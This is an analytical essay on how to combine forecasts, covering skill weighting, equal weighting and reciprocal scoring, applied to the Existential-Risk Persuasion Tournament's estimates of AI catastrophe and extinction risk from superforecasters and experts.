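In the Hybrid Forecasting Competition, Himmelstein and colleagues tested whether giving better forecasters more weight improves a crowd's forecasts. They estimated each person's skill from earlier questions, ranked everyone, and used the ranks as weights when combining forecasts on later questions. The table gives the crowd's Brier score on the later questions, of which there were 64 in the first season and 98 in the second.

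| How they weighted the crowd | Season 1 (202 people) | Season 2 (391 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Equally | 0.271 | 0.339 |
| By ability and knowledge tests alone | 0.239 | 0.331 |
| By average past accuracy | 0.251 | 0.323 |
| By an item response model of past accuracy | 0.238 | 0.324 |

Weighting by the item response model cut the error by about 12% in the first season and 4% in the second. In the first season, tests that people took before making any forecasts worked as well as the model. Himmelstein and colleagues concluded that most of the benefit comes from having some valid way to tell skilled forecasters from unskilled ones, and that better measures of skill add little. All their questions were geopolitical, and they say it is unclear how well the results would hold in other fields.

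These weights were much gentler than the odds rule would have produced. If one forecaster's log score is better than another's by 0.1 per question, the rule would favour the first by about 400 to 1 after 60 independent questions, which amounts to ignoring the second. Those odds are correct if one of the two must be exactly right. But real forecasters are all somewhat wrong in partly different ways, and averaging their forecasts cancels some of the errors. This is one reason to treat 65 to 1 as an upper limit, even for someone who accepts the choice of AI questions.

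The XPT shows that combining forecasts can improve accuracy substantially without weighting them. The median forecast was more accurate than individual forecasts by about one standard deviation, roughly the distance from the 50th percentile of participants to the 84th.

Averaging helps less when people have the same information. Atanasov and Himmelstein describe 20 equally skilled forecasters, 19 of whom give the same forecast. The twentieth may know something the others don't, but an equal-weight average counts the shared view 19 times. A group of superforecasters who have discussed questions together for years may hold fewer independent views than it has members, and so may a group of AI safety researchers who read the same arguments.

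Weighting individual participants by accuracy should also change the XPT's estimate of AI risk very little. Weights change an average only if they are correlated with the answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between short-run accuracy and estimates of long-run risk.

### When the records say little

Equal weights are the natural default when the records can't show which of two groups forecasts better, but a judge still has to decide which groups to include. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement of the XPT results pointed out that Samotsvety, Metaculus and the forecaster Peter Wildeford, whom Alexander had singled out for strong results in his 2023 forecasting contest, all gave higher estimates of AI risk than the average superforecaster. The commenter acknowledged that this was a tiny sample of forecasters Alexander happened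 to notice. Adding one such group would raise the average, and adding a second group of superforecasters would lower it.

Weighing the arguments works best after splitting the estimate into steps, because the two groups disagree more about some steps than others. Hadshar gives the median forecasts for an AI catastrophe as 2.13% for superforecasters and 12% for experts. The superforecasters' figure for extinction is 18% of their figure for catastrophe, and the experts' is 25%. These are ratios of medians, so they are only a rough guide to what any one person believed. They suggest that the groups mostly disagree about whether a catastrophe will happen, and much less about whether it would then kill almost everyone. Several XPT teams defended low estimates by arguing that people in remote places would be hard to reach. That argument is about the second step, so it can't explain most of the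 gap.

Disagreement about when AGI will arrive explains only some of the gap between the experts and the superforecasters on extinction. In the organisers' follow-up survey, the experts' median for extinction was 2%, about nine times the superforecasters'. Assuming AGI by 2070, the medians were 6% and 1%, so the experts' was still six times as high. The four AI outcomes in the XPT are evidence about how fast AI improves, so the 65 to 1 should mainly affect a judge's view of timing. A judge could fully accept the experts' view of the pace of AI and still give the two groups equal weight on how likely extinction is if AGI arrives by 2070. That would give 3.5% by the ordinary average and 2.5% by the geometric mean.

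### Scoring people on how well they predict others

Another substitute for a record is a test of how well people predict one another. Karger and colleagues' *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* recommended reciprocal scoring for long-range questions that nobody can score. Organisers split skilled forecasters into separate groups and pay each person for coming close to the other group's median. If everyone expects the others to work hard at finding the truth, the best way to match them is to do the same.

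*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) tested the incentive on 1,284 online participants, who forecast ten quantities, such as COVID-19 cases, oil prices and the weather, less than a month ahead. The researchers paid one group for accuracy, paid another (the reciprocal group) for matching a panel of superforecasters, and told a third that its forecasts would not be scored. The main measure used each person's middle estimate, with lower scores being better. The accuracy group scored −0.53, the reciprocal group −0.52 and the unscored group −0.34. On a second measure, which used the whole range of each person's estimates, the reciprocal group did slightly worse than the accuracy group (−0.51 against −0.61, p = 0.03).

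Evidence on a related method suggests that those who are best at predicting others are often also best at predicting events, though the experiment itself doesn't show this. Atanasov and Himmelstein report a study of 175 people forecasting 11 events, in which scores based on closeness to the crowd correlated at 0.66 with accuracy on the same questions and at about 0.44 on different ones. The scores were slightly better at spotting poor forecasters than at telling good ones apart.

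The XPT used reciprocal scoring for its forecasts beyond 2030. Participants gave their own forecasts and also predicted the superforecasters' and experts' forecasts. Hadshar compares everyone's median forecasts for 2100 with those of the fifth of each group who best predicted others' forecasts.

| | Everyone | Best fifth at predicting others |
|---|---|---|
| AI extinction, superforecasters | 0.38% | 0.088% |
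| AI extinction, experts | 3% | 0.24% |
| AI catastrophe, superforecasters | 2.13% | 1.82% |
| AI catastrophe, experts | 12% | 3% |

Using only the best fifth of each group would change the estimate far more than any reweighting of the two groups. The equal-weight average for extinction would fall from 1.69% to 0.16%. But the experts' best fifth was five people, so its median is one person's answer.

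The superforecasters scored better than the experts overall, but according to Hadshar, their lead came from predicting other superforecasters, and the two groups were about equally good at predicting the experts. The superforecasters are a small community who have discussed forecasts with one another for years, so they may have known what their colleagues would say. Their better score may therefore be weaker evidence for their lower estimates than it appears.

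People also tend to assume that others think as they do. Karger and colleagues report in the published XPT paper that participants who were strongly worried about AI overestimated how worried the others were. If most participants give low numbers, anyone with a high estimate who makes this mistake will get a poor reciprocal score, even if the estimate is right.

The scoring formula can make this worse. The original design penalises the squared distance from the other group's median. If that median is 0.38%, a guess of 5% is about 13 times too high and a guess of 0.001% is 380 times too low, yet the penalty for the first is about 150 times larger. When probabilities are small, a formula of this kind heavily penalises overestimates of other people's worry and barely penalises underestimates.

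Matching the crowd is evidence of accuracy only if the crowd is unbiased. *Forecast Aggregation via Peer Prediction* (2019) sets the same condition for scoring rules that use the crowd's forecast in place of the outcome. On AI progress, the XPT's crowd was wrong in the same direction all four times. Someone who exactly predicted the superforecasters' 2.3% forecast for Olympiad gold would have earned a perfect reciprocal score, but giving 2.3% as their own forecast of the event would have earned a Brier score of 0.95.

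Karger and colleagues list several ways reciprocal scoring can go wrong. Friends on opposite teams could agree on their answers, or everyone could settle on an easy guess, such as the first figure in a web search, because nobody gains by departing from it alone. For forecasts about AI, the most serious problem is private information, because a forecaster who knows something the other team doesn't scores better by leaving it out. Karger and colleagues propose using large teams. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding a fact, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.5%. That works for an obscure article, but not for unpublished results inside an AI company, which no outsider has a 10% chance of finding.

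The XPT's results also count against the idea that predicting people and predicting events are one skill. Participants who were good at predicting others' forecasts gave lower estimates of every kind of catastrophe, but accuracy on short-run events had no detectable relationship with those estimates across 38 resolved questions. Until more questions resolve, a low reciprocal score is a reason to check how carefully someone worked, but a high one is a weak reason to cut an estimate of AI risk by a factor of ten.
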